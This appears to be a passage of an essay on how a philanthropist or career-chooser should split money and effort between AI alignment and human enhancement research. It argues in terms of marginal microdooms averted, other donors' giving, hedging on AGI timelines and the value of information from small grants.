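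A small allocation is best here because the first two million dollars do more good in enhancement than in alignment. If the first million averted only 0.5 microdooms, the right allocation would be zero, no matter how neglected the field was. The *FAQ* says that philanthropists must attend to every plausible point of intervention, but that rule doesn't distinguish between these two cases and would justify a grant to almost anything.

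An estimate should count other donors' money. If they have already given the $2 million to enhancement, the next million there averts 0.5, and this funder should give everything to alignment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give at least $2 million in its enhancement round alone, so checking the existing portfolio, as TsviBT recommends, could weaken the case for a further enhancement grant as easily as strengthen it.

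Hedging is a weaker reason to fund both than it sounds. Alignment grants help most if AGI comes soon and enhancement helps only if it comes late, so a funder who supports both is more likely to do some good. But moving money from a grant that averts more microdooms across both cases to one that averts fewer lowers humanity's chance of survival. Investors diversify because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. A funder who wants only to reduce the risk has no such reason.

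A small grant can be worth making for the information it produces, if the result would redirect much larger sums. An audit of spending on the biological bottleneck might do that. A tenth of the budget for a company's running costs probably wouldn't, unless the company agreed in advance on a result that would lead the funder to stop funding it.

A person choosing a career can't expect much from putting 5% of their time into enhancement. They can still use the portfolio argument, because one career is a tiny part of what everyone concerned about AI does. The argument then depends on whether that community has too few people working on enhancement and whether this person would be good at stem cell biology.
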